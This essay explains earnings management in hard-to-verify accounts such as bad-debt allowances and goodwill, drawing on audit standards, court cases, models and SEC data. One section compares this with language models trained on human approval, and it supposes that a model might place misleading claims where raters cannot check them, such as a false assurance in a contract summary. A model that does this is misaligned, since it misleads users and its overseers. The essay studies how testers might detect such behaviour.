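# Earnings manipulation in hard-to-audit accounts, and what it can teach tests of misleading AI systems

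## Accruals, audits and the question of intent

Earnings management means choosing accounting treatments or business actions to reach a desired profit figure, whether or not the rules allow it. Managers can do it most safely in accounts that outsiders cannot check well, such as estimated bad debts, insurance reserves and goodwill (roughly, the premium a company paid when it bought another business). A misstatement is a reported figure that departs from the accounting rules, whatever the cause. For about four decades, accounting researchers have studied where misstatements occur and tried to tell whether managers made them on purpose.

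People who test AI systems face a similar question. Developers train many of these systems on human approval, and the humans miss things, so a system might end up making most of its errors where they cannot check. Nobody has yet established whether the accounting methods carry over to that case.

### Profit without cash

A hypothetical small firm sells office furniture to other businesses, always on credit. In its first year it delivers goods worth 1,000,000. Customers pay 700,000 of that before the year ends, and the firm pays 650,000 for stock, wages and rent, all of which it uses up within the year. Its cash flow is therefore 50,000.

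That number is a poor guide to how the year went, because customers still owe 300,000 for furniture they already have. The firm's accountant adds the 300,000 to profit and then subtracts an allowance for bad debts, which is an estimate of how much customers will never pay. Both adjustments are accruals. An accrual is the part of reported profit that is not cash received or paid in the period, so for any firm:

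profit = cash flow + accruals

Suppose the accountant expects 5% of credit sales to go unpaid. The allowance is then 50,000 and profit is 300,000. Now the finance director changes the rate to 2%.

| | Allowance at 5% | Allowance at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Unpaid sales | +300,000 | +300,000 |
| Bad-debt allowance | −50,000 | −20,000 |
| Profit | 300,000 | 330,000 |

Profit has risen by 30,000, or a tenth, without any extra sales. No document can settle which rate is right, because the rate is a forecast of what these particular customers will do. Invoices show that the firm sold the goods, and bank statements show who has paid so far. An older firm could also look up what share of its earlier sales went unpaid. The finance director may defend the lower rate by pointing to strict credit checks or a healthy economy, and may be sincere.

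If customers eventually fail to pay 50,000, the firm must charge the missing 30,000 against a later year's profit. A firm with profit to spare can also do the opposite, setting the allowance too high and releasing the excess in a lean year. This is known as keeping a cookie-jar reserve. A hindsight check compares the original estimate with the eventual outcome, but it comes too late for an investor who bought shares because of the 330,000 figure.

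### How far an outsider can check

Verifiability is the extent to which an independent checker, with the time and evidence available, can establish whether a reported item is right. It varies widely from item to item within one set of accounts.

Cash in a bank is among the easiest assets to verify. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, requires auditors to get evidence about cash from whoever holds it, either by asking for written confirmation or by looking directly at the holder's records, because a knowledgeable outsider is generally a more reliable source than the company alone. Auditors should treat unpaid customer invoices the same way, but they may use shipping documents and later payments instead if experience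 suggests that customers won't reply.

A customer's reply confirms that the debt exists, but not that the customer will pay it. So the furniture firm's 300,000 of unpaid sales is fairly easy to verify, but the allowance set against those sales is not.

A careful auditor can also check physical stock. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, suggests looking for goods stacked in hollow squares. For financial instruments, the PCAOB's *AS 2501* treats values taken from trades of identical instruments in an active market as generally less risky than values based on similar instruments or unobservable inputs. Bad-debt allowances are harder to check, and insurance reserves are often harder still, since some claims take many years to settle.

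Goodwill belongs at or near the bottom. An accountant calculates it as the price of an acquisition minus the fair value of the assets acquired, net of debts. The company must then test every year whether the goodwill has lost value, and that test relies largely on forecasts. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a large example in *Fait v. Regions Financial Corp* (2011). Regions, a bank holding company, bought a rival in 2006 for about $10 billion in stock and attributed $6.6 billion of goodwill to the deal. It continued to report total goodwill of $11.5 billion through the first three quarters of 2008, as the mortgage market collapsed. In January 2009, it announced a $6 billion write-down. An auditor can eventually see whether a customer paid an invoice, but no single later event would have shown in which quarter that goodwill lost its value.

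### What an auditor does

Auditors rarely examine every item, because the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit, so they test a sample and project the results to the whole account. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor tests 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is a twentieth of the items, the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor compares that with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account could hold without making the financial statements materially wrong. Sampling works well on invoices but does little to test the furniture firm's allowance, since every invoice in the sample could be correct and the 2% still far too low.

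Materiality is the threshold above which an error matters to someone relying on the accounts. Many companies and auditors start from 5% of profit, which for the furniture firm is about 15,000. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accepts the 5% figure only as a first step. It lists reasons why a smaller error might matter, such as that it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or triggers a manager's bonus. It also lists, as a consideration, whether the error is in something that can be measured precisely or in an estimate, and how imprecise that estimate must be.

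In practice, errors above the threshold can also be judged immaterial. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read correspondence between the SEC and companies about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers judged the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. These cases had drawn the regulator's questions, so they may not be typical, but they show how much room the threshold leaves for argument.

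AS 2501 gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can combine: test how the company arrived at its number, work out an independent number, or look at what happened after the balance-sheet date. The independent number may be a range. Under the PCAOB's AS 2810, if the company's estimate falls outside the range of reasonable values, the auditor counts only the gap to the nearest reasonable value as a misstatement.

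If the furniture firm's auditor concludes that any rate from 3% to 5% is reasonable, the firm's 2% is misstated only by the distance to 3%, or 10,000. That is about 3% of reported profit and below the usual starting threshold, although the director's change of rate added 30,000 to profit. If the evidence supports a range from 2% to 5%, there is ordinarily no misstatement. Vaguer items tend to have wider ranges, which let a manager shift more profit without creating a material misstatement.

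Under the standard, the auditor should consider whether management is biased when each estimate is reasonable alone but all of them push profit the same way, when estimates jump from one end of the range to the other between years, or when managers correct only errors that lean in one direction. But the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a guidance note, warns that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. Inspectors were still finding auditors who had failed to identify the main assumptions behind an estimate, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025).

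### Error, earnings management and fraud

The furniture firm's 2% could have come about in several ways, all of which produce the same ledger entry. The accountant may have overlooked the bankruptcy of a large customer, which is an honest error. Or 2% may have been a sensible estimate that a recession later proved wrong, in which case there was no misstatement. Or the evidence may have supported anything from 2% to 5%, and the finance director picked 2% because a bonus depended on it, which is earnings management within the rules. Or the firm's own credit team may have forecast 5%, and the director hid the forecast and wrote 2%. That is an irregularity, meaning a deliberate misstatement, and if the amount is material it is also fraud as auditors use the word.

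Auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent, which AS 2401 says is hard to determine. The standard lists three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to rationalize the act. Rationalization further blurs the distinction between fraud and error, because a manager may regard a material misstatement as merely an aggressive reading of complicated rules, or as a temporary fix that better results will soon correct. The PCAOB also notes that fraudulent reporting is often carried out by deliberately misstating estimates.

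*The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 375 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, on how many companies use their discretion within the rules to report earnings that misrepresent performance. Executives at public companies estimated that about 20% of companies do this in any given year, on average, and those at private companies estimated closer to 30%. The public-company executives put the typical distortion at about 10 cents on each dollar of earnings, roughly the same as the effect of the furniture firm's change of rate. Respondents thought about a third of the misrepresenting companies were pushing earnings down. In an interview, one executive recalled that earnings per share could come out anywhere from $1.45 to $1.55, and that managers sat around asking "what do we want the number to be within that range?"

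The survey asked about companies in general, so respondents did not have to admit to manipulating earnings themselves. This also means that its percentages are informed impressions rather than counts of actual cases. They are still useful because published accounts seldom show what a manager was thinking.

Courts have to decide whether someone intended to deceive, a state of mind the law calls scienter. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a small brokerage had taken customers' money for accounts that did not exist, and had hidden the scheme partly through a rule that only he could open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors for negligently failing to notice the scheme, but expressly did not accuse them of fraud, and lost. The Court held that private plaintiffs suing under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange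 Act, the main US anti-fraud provision, must allege an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. It left open whether recklessness could be enough, and appeals courts have since generally accepted that it can.

The SEC can bring some cases without proving scienter, or intent to deceive. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b) and one part of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, but not under the other two parts of section 17(a). SEC staff have also warned that deliberate misstatements too small to be material can still break the law on company record-keeping.

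Investors who sue over a false statement in a share-offering document ordinarily need not prove intent. In the Regions case, though, the Second Circuit held that estimates of goodwill and loan-loss reserves are statements of opinion, because no objective standard determines them. The investors therefore had to allege that the bank did not believe its own figures. They had pointed mainly to the collapsing housing market, which the court found insufficient, and their suit failed. The Supreme Court loosened this rule in *Omnicare* (2015), under which a sincere opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Even so, the harder an account is to verify, the more a case depends on other evidence such as emails, internal forecasts and testimony. Researchers who work from published accounts usually lack such evidence, so they have to argue from patterns in which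 accounts are wrong, in which direction, and who gained.

### The same question about an AI system

Many developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers from the model, and the developer fits a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher.

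The rater is the person who judges a model's output, or another model standing in for that person. The model is rewarded for the rater's approval, which tracks the truth only as well as the rater can check it. Suppose a model summarizes a 200-page contract for a rater who has five minutes to check the summary. The rater will probably penalize a wrong date on the first page but not a false assurance that no clause limits the supplier's liability. The rater may even prefer that assurance to an honest "unclear".

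If a model's errors are concentrated in claims that are hard to check, that alone does not show optimized misleading, meaning errors the system makes because training rewarded them for getting past the rater. One reason is that claims that are hard to check are often also hard to get right. To show optimized misleading, a tester has to establish what training rewarded. Unlike the court, the tester does not have to determine intent or what the model believes, because the definition applies whether or not the system intends anything.

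| In company accounts | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Manager who prepares the accounts | Model that writes the answer |
| Auditor | Rater |
| Bonus tied to profit | Reward tied to the rater's approval |
| Account, such as cash or goodwill | Type of claim, such as a date or a statement about a whole document |

The counterparts are loose, most obviously because an auditor does not set the manager's bonus, while the rater's verdict supplies the model's reward.

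## Why deliberate and honest errors both gather in hard-to-audit accounts

Suppose most of the misstatements in a company's accounts are in its bad-debt allowance and almost none are in its cash. A dishonest manager could produce that pattern through strategic placement, which means putting misstatements where auditors are least likely to catch them. But honest mistakes alone could produce it too. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how. The model is not a published result, although published models of biased reporting take a similar form.

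### A manager with two accounts

A manager can overstate profit through two accounts. One is unpaid invoices, which an auditor can check with customers, and the other is the bad-debt allowance, which the auditor can check only loosely. The manager chooses a bias b in each account, measured in percentage points of profit. Each point is worth k to the manager, perhaps through a bonus. The expected cost of detection is half of c times b squared, so doubling a bias quadruples its cost. The manager therefore maximizes:

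k × (b₁ + b₂) − ½ × (c₁ × b₁² + c₂ × b₂²)

A little more bias in an account brings in k per point and costs c × b per point. The manager keeps adding bias until the two are equal, so in each account:

b = k / c

If k is 2, and c is 10 for the invoices and 1 for the allowance, the manager overstates profit by 0.2 points through the invoices and 2 points through the allowance. The allowance therefore accounts for about 91% of the total overstatement. The manager still biases the invoices a little because the first small misstatement in any account has almost no downside.

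In this model, k determines how much bias there is and c determines how it is divided between the accounts. If k doubles, the biases become 0.4 and 4, but the allowance still holds 91% of the total. We therefore can't infer the strength of the manager's motive from where the bias is. If the manager wants to save profit for a lean year, k is negative and both biases become understatements.

The cost c depends on where the auditor looks as well as on how easily an account can be verified. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* reports an experiment in which auditors divided limited resources among several accounts. Without prompting, they concentrated on the accounts that looked risky, which would let a manager hide misstatements in the others. When prompted to think about how managers would respond to their plans, they used more resources and put almost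 all of the increase into "low-risk" accounts. A manager may therefore prefer to misstate an easily verified account that nobody checks rather than a vague one that a specialist examines.

### Honest errors in the same two accounts

Suppose instead that the manager is honest, but staff make errors worth 1 point of profit in each account. The auditor removes 90% of the error in the invoices but only 20% in the allowance, so the published accounts contain 0.1 points of error in the invoices and 0.8 in the allowance. This is selective correction, in which checkers remove the errors they find and the remaining errors are concentrated where they are hard to find. Similarly, if a rater penalizes only the mistakes they notice, a language model's remaining mistakes could be concentrated where raters are unlikely to notice them.

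Hard-to-audit items, such as forecasts of bad debts, also tend to be harder to estimate. If honest errors in the bad-debt allowance are three times as large as those in the invoices before the audit, honest errors will still be concentrated in the allowance afterward, even if the auditor checks both equally well.

| | Invoices | Allowance | Share in allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate bias (k = 2) | 0.2 | 2 | 91% |
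| Equal honest errors; auditor removes 90% and 20% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% |
| Honest errors of 1 and 3; auditor removes half of each | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Honest errors of 1 and 3; auditor removes 90% and 20% | 0.1 | 2.4 | 96% |

An investigator who knew only the last column could not tell which manager was dishonest. The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, and nobody outside a real company knows k, c or the auditor's success rate. Almost any concentration of errors could therefore come from strategic placement, selective correction, the difficulty of the accounts, or a mixture of these.

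The PCAOB's fraud standard reflects the same overlap. Under it, auditors looking for inappropriate journal entries should consider accounts that contain significant estimates and accounts that have been prone to errors in the past. These are sensible places to look, but an error found there could still be honest.

There is some evidence that companies make more honest errors when their accounting is more difficult. In a letter to the SEC, Fang (2021) submitted a paper written with Allen Huang and Wenyu Wang on misstatements by US companies from 1996 to 2005. Honest misstatements were more common at companies with more line items in their accounts and at companies with greater exposure to rules on mergers, hedging, leases and warranties, which executives had described as potential minefields. Companies made honest misstatements in 2.75% of company-quarters and deliberate ones in 1.21%. If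 all we know is that a company misstated its accounts, an honest error is therefore more likely than a deliberate one, though these figures exclude undetected misstatements.

The errors auditors record are an unreliable guide to the ones they miss. In the example with equal honest errors, the auditor catches 0.9 points in the invoices and 0.2 in the allowance, so most of the recorded errors are in the invoices even though most of the remaining ones are in the allowance. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, warn that studies of detected errors usually assume that undetected errors are similar. They also describe how auditors who wrongly judge an account to be low-risk test it less and find fewer errors, which seems to confirm their judgement.

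Caster and colleagues cite a study of 28 audits of property and casualty insurers, which found that loss reserves (estimates of what claims will cost) and reinsurance were the accounts most prone to errors. If auditors miss a larger share of the errors in reserves than in other accounts, the errors were probably even more concentrated in reserves than the study found. But the auditors may have examined reserves more closely than other accounts, in which case this conclusion doesn't follow.

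### Predictions that differ

The three explanations make different predictions about things other than location.

| What an investigator could observe | Strategic placement | Selective correction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | The direction that benefits the manager | Both directions, unless checks catch one more easily | Both directions, unless preparers share a bias such as optimism |
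| Effect of a bigger gain from misstating | Errors grow, most of all in hard-to-audit accounts | None | None |
| Effect on draft accounts when managers expect tighter checks | Errors shrink or move | None, though fewer errors survive the audit | None |
| Later reversal | Mostly one way, and tied to the manager's incentives | Both ways | Both ways, with larger swings |
| What the preparer knew | A better figure than the one reported | No better figure | No better figure |

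Each of these predictions has complications. Checking can itself skew the **direction** of the remaining errors, although direction looks like the simplest test. Caster and colleagues describe five studies of the confirmation letters that auditors send to customers. The researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements, but the letters caught more of the overstatements, presumably because customers have more reason to dispute a bill that is too high. The remaining errors would then lean towards understatement without anyone intending it. Fang, Huang and Wang raise the opposite concern about errors found after publication. Investors may be keener to find inflated profits, so known errors could lean towards overstatement even if honest errors fall equally in both directions.

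An incentive contrast tests the response to incentives by comparing similar reporters, one of whom gains more from a misstatement. If k is 3 at one company and 2 at another, the model predicts an extra 0.1 points of bias in the first company's invoices, an extra point in its allowance, and no difference in honest errors. The contrast should therefore be easiest to see in the accounts that are hardest to audit. The researcher has to compare amounts of bias, because the allowance's share of it is 91% at both companies. In practice, boards don't set bonuses at random. A fast-growing company may offer its managers larger bonuses and also have customers whose payments are harder to predict, so its honest errors may differ too.

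A change in checking is informative only if the researcher knows when the manager learned of it. Suppose the auditor announces in advance that a credit specialist will examine the allowance, and c rises from 1 to 2. A dishonest manager cuts the bias in the allowance from 2 points to 1 before the specialist arrives. An honest accountant's draft still contains the same error, and the specialist removes more of it. The published accounts improve in both cases, so the useful evidence is in the drafts. But an honest accountant who expects a specialist may also take more care, which would improve the draft too.

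When the allowance becomes riskier, the manager in the model leaves the invoices alone, but a manager who must add exactly 2.2 points to reach a profit target would move some of the bias into them. The best way to reach the target is now to put about 0.37 points into the invoices, up from 0.2, and about 1.83 into the allowance, only slightly down from 2. Whether real managers do this is an empirical question, but the example shows that the answer depends on what they are trying to achieve.

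**Reversal** is easy to misread because honest accruals reverse too. The furniture firm would have to make up a shortfall in its allowance whether the finance director had set it too low deliberately or by mistake. A run of reversals in one direction would suggest manipulation, particularly after years in which managers had much to gain. The PCAOB requires auditors to review the previous year's estimates in hindsight for possible bias, though the review is not meant to question judgements the auditor made on the information available at the time. Under an earlier version of the international standard on *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Accounting Estimates, and Related Disclosures*, a gap between estimate and outcome is not necessarily a misstatement.

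Evidence of what the preparer knew comes closest to showing whether an error was deliberate, but published accounts rarely contain it. If the furniture firm's director hid the credit team's higher forecast, neither selective correction nor the difficulty of the estimate would explain the gap.

### When readers cannot see the motive

The minimal model treats the gain from reporting higher profit as fixed. In practice, the gain depends on whether investors believe the profit figure. Fischer and Verrecchia built this into a model in 2000, and Nguyen (2015) sets out the derivation in *Reporting Bias*.

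In their model, a manager sees the company's earnings, e. These equal true earnings v plus an honest accounting error n, which the manager cannot separate out. The manager adds a bias b and reports r = e + b. Investors see only r and set the share price P. The manager maximizes:

x × P − ½ × c × b²

Here x is how much the manager gains from a higher share price. It can be negative, for a manager who wants the price to fall. Investors know the average of x and how much it varies, but not its value for this manager. In equilibrium the price rises by β for each extra unit of reported earnings, and the manager's best bias is:

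b = β × x / c

This is the formula k / c again, with k equal to β × x. What's new is that β depends on how far investors can trust the report:

β = V / (V + N + (β/c)² × X)

V, N and X are the variances of true earnings, honest errors and managers' motives. The last term in the denominator is the variance of the bias. The more a report varies because of errors or hidden motives, the less investors respond to it.

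In an invented example, two companies each have V = 1, N = 0, X = 4 and a manager whose x is 2. At the easy-to-audit company, c is 10, β is about 0.96 and the bias is about 0.19, compared with 0.2 in the minimal model. At the hard-to-audit company, c is 1, β is 0.5 and the bias is 1, compared with 2 in the minimal model. Investors' distrust barely changes the bias at the first company and halves it at the second, where it is still about five times as large.

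Investors also subtract the bias they expect on average. If the average x is 2, they already allow for a bias of 1, so the manager at the hard-to-audit company gains nothing overall by misreporting. But if the manager reported honestly, the price would fall by 0.5, because investors would subtract the bias anyway. The manager therefore bears the cost of misreporting only to avoid that fall. A company's accounts can be biased even though investors are not fooled on average, so evidence that investors see through a type of bias does not show that managers have stopped using it.

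A researcher with only the published accounts is in much the same position as the investors. A high reported figure r may reflect good business, an honest error or a deliberate bias. If the researcher also had the manager's private figure e, they could calculate the bias exactly, as r − e.

In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, more honest error makes investors respond less to reported profit, which makes bias less worthwhile. Fang, Huang and Wang add an opposing effect, which they call camouflage. Deliberate misstatements are harder to recognize where honest ones are common, so c falls as honest errors increase. In their data, companies were more likely to misstate deliberately as honest misstatements became more common in their industry, up to a point, after which the relationship reversed. That point was high compared with typical error rates, so camouflage was probably the stronger effect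 at most companies.

The evidence is indirect. The three researchers used an existing classification based on fraud-related wording, enforcement actions and investigations, so "deliberate" means roughly what companies or authorities treated as deliberate. If the result holds, difficulty and strategic placement are compatible explanations. An account that produces many honest mistakes is also a good place to hide a dishonest one, and showing that an estimate was hard to make does not rule out that the manager misstated it deliberately.

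### When managers change the business instead

Managers can also raise this year's profit without misstating anything. The furniture firm could offer a steep discount in December to customers who would otherwise have ordered in January. The sales are genuine, and an auditor who checks the invoices will find them correct, but the firm has given up money to move profit into this year. Accounting researchers call this real earnings management. Ewert and Wagenhofer (2011), in *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality*, note that accounting choices usually reverse in later periods, whereas changes to real transactions usually cost the company cash and do not fully reverse.

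In an influential model from 2005, the same two researchers showed that tighter accounting standards can push managers towards these real decisions. Tighter standards reduce accounting bias, so investors trust reported profit more. Each extra unit of profit then raises the share price further, which gives managers more reason to generate profit by distorting the business. In the invented example above, raising c from 1 to 10 increased β from 0.5 to about 0.96. A manager who found a real way to add a unit of profit would gain almost twice as much from it, at least until investors learned to discount for that too. This mechanism is less obvious than substitution, in which a manager who can no longer adjust the allowance offers a discount instead.

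*Analytical research in accounting* (Wagenhofer, 2023) gives two other reasons, besides this mechanism, why real and accounting manipulation might replace each other. Managers may aim for a particular profit figure and choose the cheapest mix of methods to reach it, in which case researchers should look at companies that just beat a target. Or detailed rules may restrict accounting choices while encouraging managers to design transactions around them. The 2005 mechanism can be tested separately, because it predicts that share prices should follow reported profit more closely after standards tighten, even though real manipulation has increased.

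Tighter standards may still be worth having. *Modeling the Effect of Tightening Accounting Standards on Earnings Management*, a follow-up with different assumptions, also finds that real manipulation increases, but that total earnings management falls. Real manipulation, such as a discount, leaves no error in the accounts to locate, so a fall in misstatements could mean that managers have become more honest or that they have started distorting the business instead.

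People who check accounts respond to incentives too. *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2016) models a manager, an auditor and a regulator. The auditor can correct both honest errors and deliberate bias, while the regulator looks only for bias. Stronger enforcement always reduces bias in the model. Once enforcement is strong enough, however, the auditor has less to fear from undetected manipulation and puts in less effort, so more honest errors survive. In this draft, the overall quality of the accounts could fall as a result. According to Wagenhofer's summary of the version published in 2019, however, stronger enforcement improves quality except where a company's internal controls are inefficient.

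## What auditors and regulators have caught

Auditors see company accounts in draft, including manipulation that never reaches investors. *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) draws on reports from 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms of the time. They described 515 attempts they believed clients had made to manage earnings, and reported whether they had made the client change its figures.

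About a quarter of the attempts involved reserves, more than any other category. Revenue recognition (when a company records a sale and at what amount) accounted for 15%, and mergers and acquisitions for 14%.

### Noticed but not corrected

The auditors corrected 44% of the attempts. *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses* (Yim, 2013) summarizes why they let the others pass. In 21% of all attempts, the auditor believed the client had complied with the accounting rules. In 17%, the auditor lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. The remaining 18% passed for other reasons, usually because the amount was immaterial.

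The 17% is nearly 90 attempts that an auditor noticed and suspected but could not stop. In the previous section's invented examples, errors went uncorrected because the auditor missed them. A vague account can therefore protect a manager both because manipulation there is hard to spot and because it is hard to prove once spotted.

*Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) breaks down the corrections by the kind of accounting standard involved. A standard counts as precise if it sets a numerical threshold or specifically allows or forbids a treatment. For example, a lease standard of the time required companies to treat a lease much like a purchase if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life. By contrast, the standard on possible future losses required companies to record a loss if it was "probable", a word that auditors interpreted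 in quite different ways. The paper also separates managers who relied on a judgement or estimate from those who changed a transaction, for instance by negotiating a slightly shorter lease.

| Share of attempts that auditors corrected | Judgement or estimate | Changed transaction | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |

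Auditors had the most success when they could point to a precise rule that the client had broken, and the least when the client had arranged a transaction to satisfy one, though there were only 46 cases of the latter. Under imprecise standards, auditors often explained that they couldn't prove the client wrong, or that the client had lowered this year's profit, which looked cautious or immaterial.

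The auditors also often said that clients who broke precise rules seemed unaware of them, so some of the 97 corrected "attempts" in that group may have been honest errors. The survey recorded what auditors believed about their clients' motives, and auditors can mistake an error for manipulation or manipulation for an error.

The auditors' corrections seem to have changed the pattern only slightly, since imprecise standards governed 61% of all the attempts and 66% of those that survived. The concentration in the drafts would fit managers placing their attempts strategically, but it could also mean that most of the decisions open to managers fall under imprecise standards. The survey doesn't count the decisions that managers made honestly, so it can't separate these explanations. It also leaves out attempts that the auditors missed, which may have been even more concentrated in vague accounts.

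Nelson and colleagues also found that managers more often tried to raise current profit than to lower it, but that auditors were more likely to correct the attempts that raised it. Auditors were more likely to insist on a correction when they judged the amount material or when the client was small. They may have been more lenient with large clients because they wanted to keep them, or because a given sum matters less in a large company's accounts.

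Experiments can isolate the effect of vagueness better than a survey can. Nelson describes one by Salterio and Koonce, who asked audit managers and partners to rule on a client's accounting choice. When all the precedents pointed the same way, the auditors tended to follow them, but when the precedents were mixed, they tended to allow the more aggressive choice. In another experiment, auditors read a vague standard more conservatively when the client exposed them to a higher risk of lawsuits. So vague guidance seems to let auditors follow their own incentives, which often, but not always, favour the client.

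Other studies suggest that precise rules don't always restrain managers. Segovia, Arnold and Sutton (2009), in *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact*, found that 114 experienced auditors were more willing to let clients manage earnings under detailed rules than under broad principles. *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting* found in an experiment that precise standards reduced upward earnings management when preparers had long-term incentives, but increased it when incentives stressed short-term targets. Based on the table above, one reason for the disagreement may be that a precise rule helps the auditor when a client has simply ignored it, but helps the client when there was time to design a transaction around it.

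### What regulators prosecuted

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress ordered the SEC to study which areas of financial reporting were most open to manipulation. The SEC reviewed the 515 enforcement actions it had filed between July 1997 and July 2002, which came from 227 investigations. (The match with the 515 attempts in the auditor survey is a coincidence.) In 157 of those investigations, the SEC charged at least one senior manager.

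Improper revenue featured in 126 investigations and improper expenses in 101. These numbers overlap because most investigations involved several kinds of misconduct. Of the revenue investigations, 81 involved sales recorded at the wrong time, 80 involved fictitious revenue, and 21 involved real sales recorded at the wrong value, for example because the company had ignored the customer's right to return the goods.

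Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, covered a longer period. They read 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had allegedly misstated their financial statements in specific quarters or years. They recorded which accounts each company had allegedly misstated. Their results look much like the SEC's, partly because the two studies include many of the same cases.

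| Type of misstatement | SEC: share of 227 investigations | Dechow and colleagues: share of 676 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56% | 54% |
| Costs recorded as assets (the SEC figure includes costs deferred or left out) | 22% | 27% |
| Inventory | 11% | 13% |
| Bad debts (the SEC figure includes loan losses) | 8% | 4% |
| Restructuring and other reserves | 7% | 6% |
| Failure to write down assets | 2% | Not listed separately |

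These percentages count cases rather than money because the releases don't report amounts consistently, so they can't be compared with the shares in the previous section's model, which are shares of the total overstatement. Only three of the SEC's investigations involved off-balance-sheet arrangements, which Enron became notorious for using, but the SEC warned that the counts did not necessarily reflect the harm to investors. Both studies also mostly cover a period before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, had much time to change how auditors worked.

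Dechow and colleagues also measured how much of each company's balance sheet was open to judgement. They call an asset soft if it is neither cash nor property, plant and equipment:

soft-asset share = (total assets − cash − property, plant and equipment) / total assets

In years when companies had allegedly overstated profit, soft assets averaged 64% of their total assets, compared with 51% for companies generally. This was statistically the clearest difference tested between the two groups. The accused companies' share was also higher in those years than in their own earlier years, at 65% against 60%.

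Evidence about soft assets doesn't establish that managers misstate accounts where the assets are vague, because soft assets include ordinary unpaid invoices, which auditors can check fairly well. They also exclude the kind of account that WorldCom used in one of the largest frauds of the period, when senior officials had staff record operating costs as capital assets.

The fraud could also have caused some of the difference. A fictitious sale usually creates a fictitious unpaid invoice, which is a soft asset. If a company has assets of 100, of which 51 are soft, fake invoices of 10 would raise its soft-asset share to 55%. Reaching 64% would take fake invoices of about 36, so fakes alone are unlikely to explain the gap between misstating companies and the rest. The smaller rise within the misstating companies, from 60% to 65%, would take fake invoices worth roughly 15% of the company's real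 assets. That is still a lot, but fakes could plausibly explain part of the rise.

The type of business matters as well. Computer companies made up about 20% of the misstating companies but 11% of companies generally, and the researchers chose not to match companies by industry. A software company may have few buildings and be under strong pressure to report growth. Its high share of soft assets would then help predict a misstatement even if the misstatement was not in those assets.

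### Why revenue leads

Reserves led the auditors' list, but bad debts, loan losses and other reserves appeared in at most 36 of the SEC's 227 investigations. Failures to write down assets such as goodwill appeared in only five. If managers hide misstatements where auditors can't check, we might expect these accounts to dominate the SEC's cases.

Differences in counting explain some of this. The survey sorted attempts by their main approach, whereas one SEC investigation could count under several headings. Nearly every company has revenue, but many have no restructuring reserve to misstate. Dechow and colleagues note that companies that misstate revenue frequently misstate their bad-debt allowance too, so a tally with revenue at the top can hide a problem with an estimate. Managers may also gain more from false revenue than from other false profit, because investors follow sales growth closely.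 In the earlier model, k may therefore be larger for revenue.

Two other explanations matter more to anyone using these data. Regulators may mostly bring cases they can prove, or managers who commit large frauds may need more profit than they can add by manipulating estimates.

The first evidence for **proof** is how the SEC chooses companies. Dechow and colleagues explain that the agency has a limited budget and selects cases with strong evidence. Often the company has already restated its accounts, the press has raised questions or an insider has come forward.

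Fake or mistimed sales tend to leave this kind of evidence. The SEC alleged that executives at Sirena Apparel, a clothing company, had staff set the computer clock back so that April shipments would carry March dates, and that they ordered false shipping records. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for doing that, whereas a finance director who lowers the estimated bad-debt rate from 5% to 2% can usually offer one.

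When the SEC did pursue an estimate, it could sometimes rely on similar evidence. Insignia Solutions, a software company, set aside an allowance for returned products and tracked how much stock its distributors and resellers held. According to the SEC, sales managers granted generous return rights in side letters, separate agreements that change the terms of a sale. They also had a subordinate report only 10% of the stock that one reseller held. As a result, the allowance was too low. The SEC could show that people had falsified the information behind the estimate, so it did not have to argue about what return rate was reasonable.

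The case for **size** is easiest to see with the furniture firm. Its finance director added 30,000 to profit by setting aside 20,000 for bad debts instead of 50,000. Suppose that sales stay the same, that customers fail to pay 50,000 of each year's sales, and that the losses all become apparent the following year. In the second year, the firm has to charge the missing 30,000 against profit. If it sets aside 20,000 again, its total charge is 50,000 and that year's profit is not overstated. Even if it sets aside nothing, it overstates the second year's profit by only 20,000, and by the third year it has no allowance left to cut.

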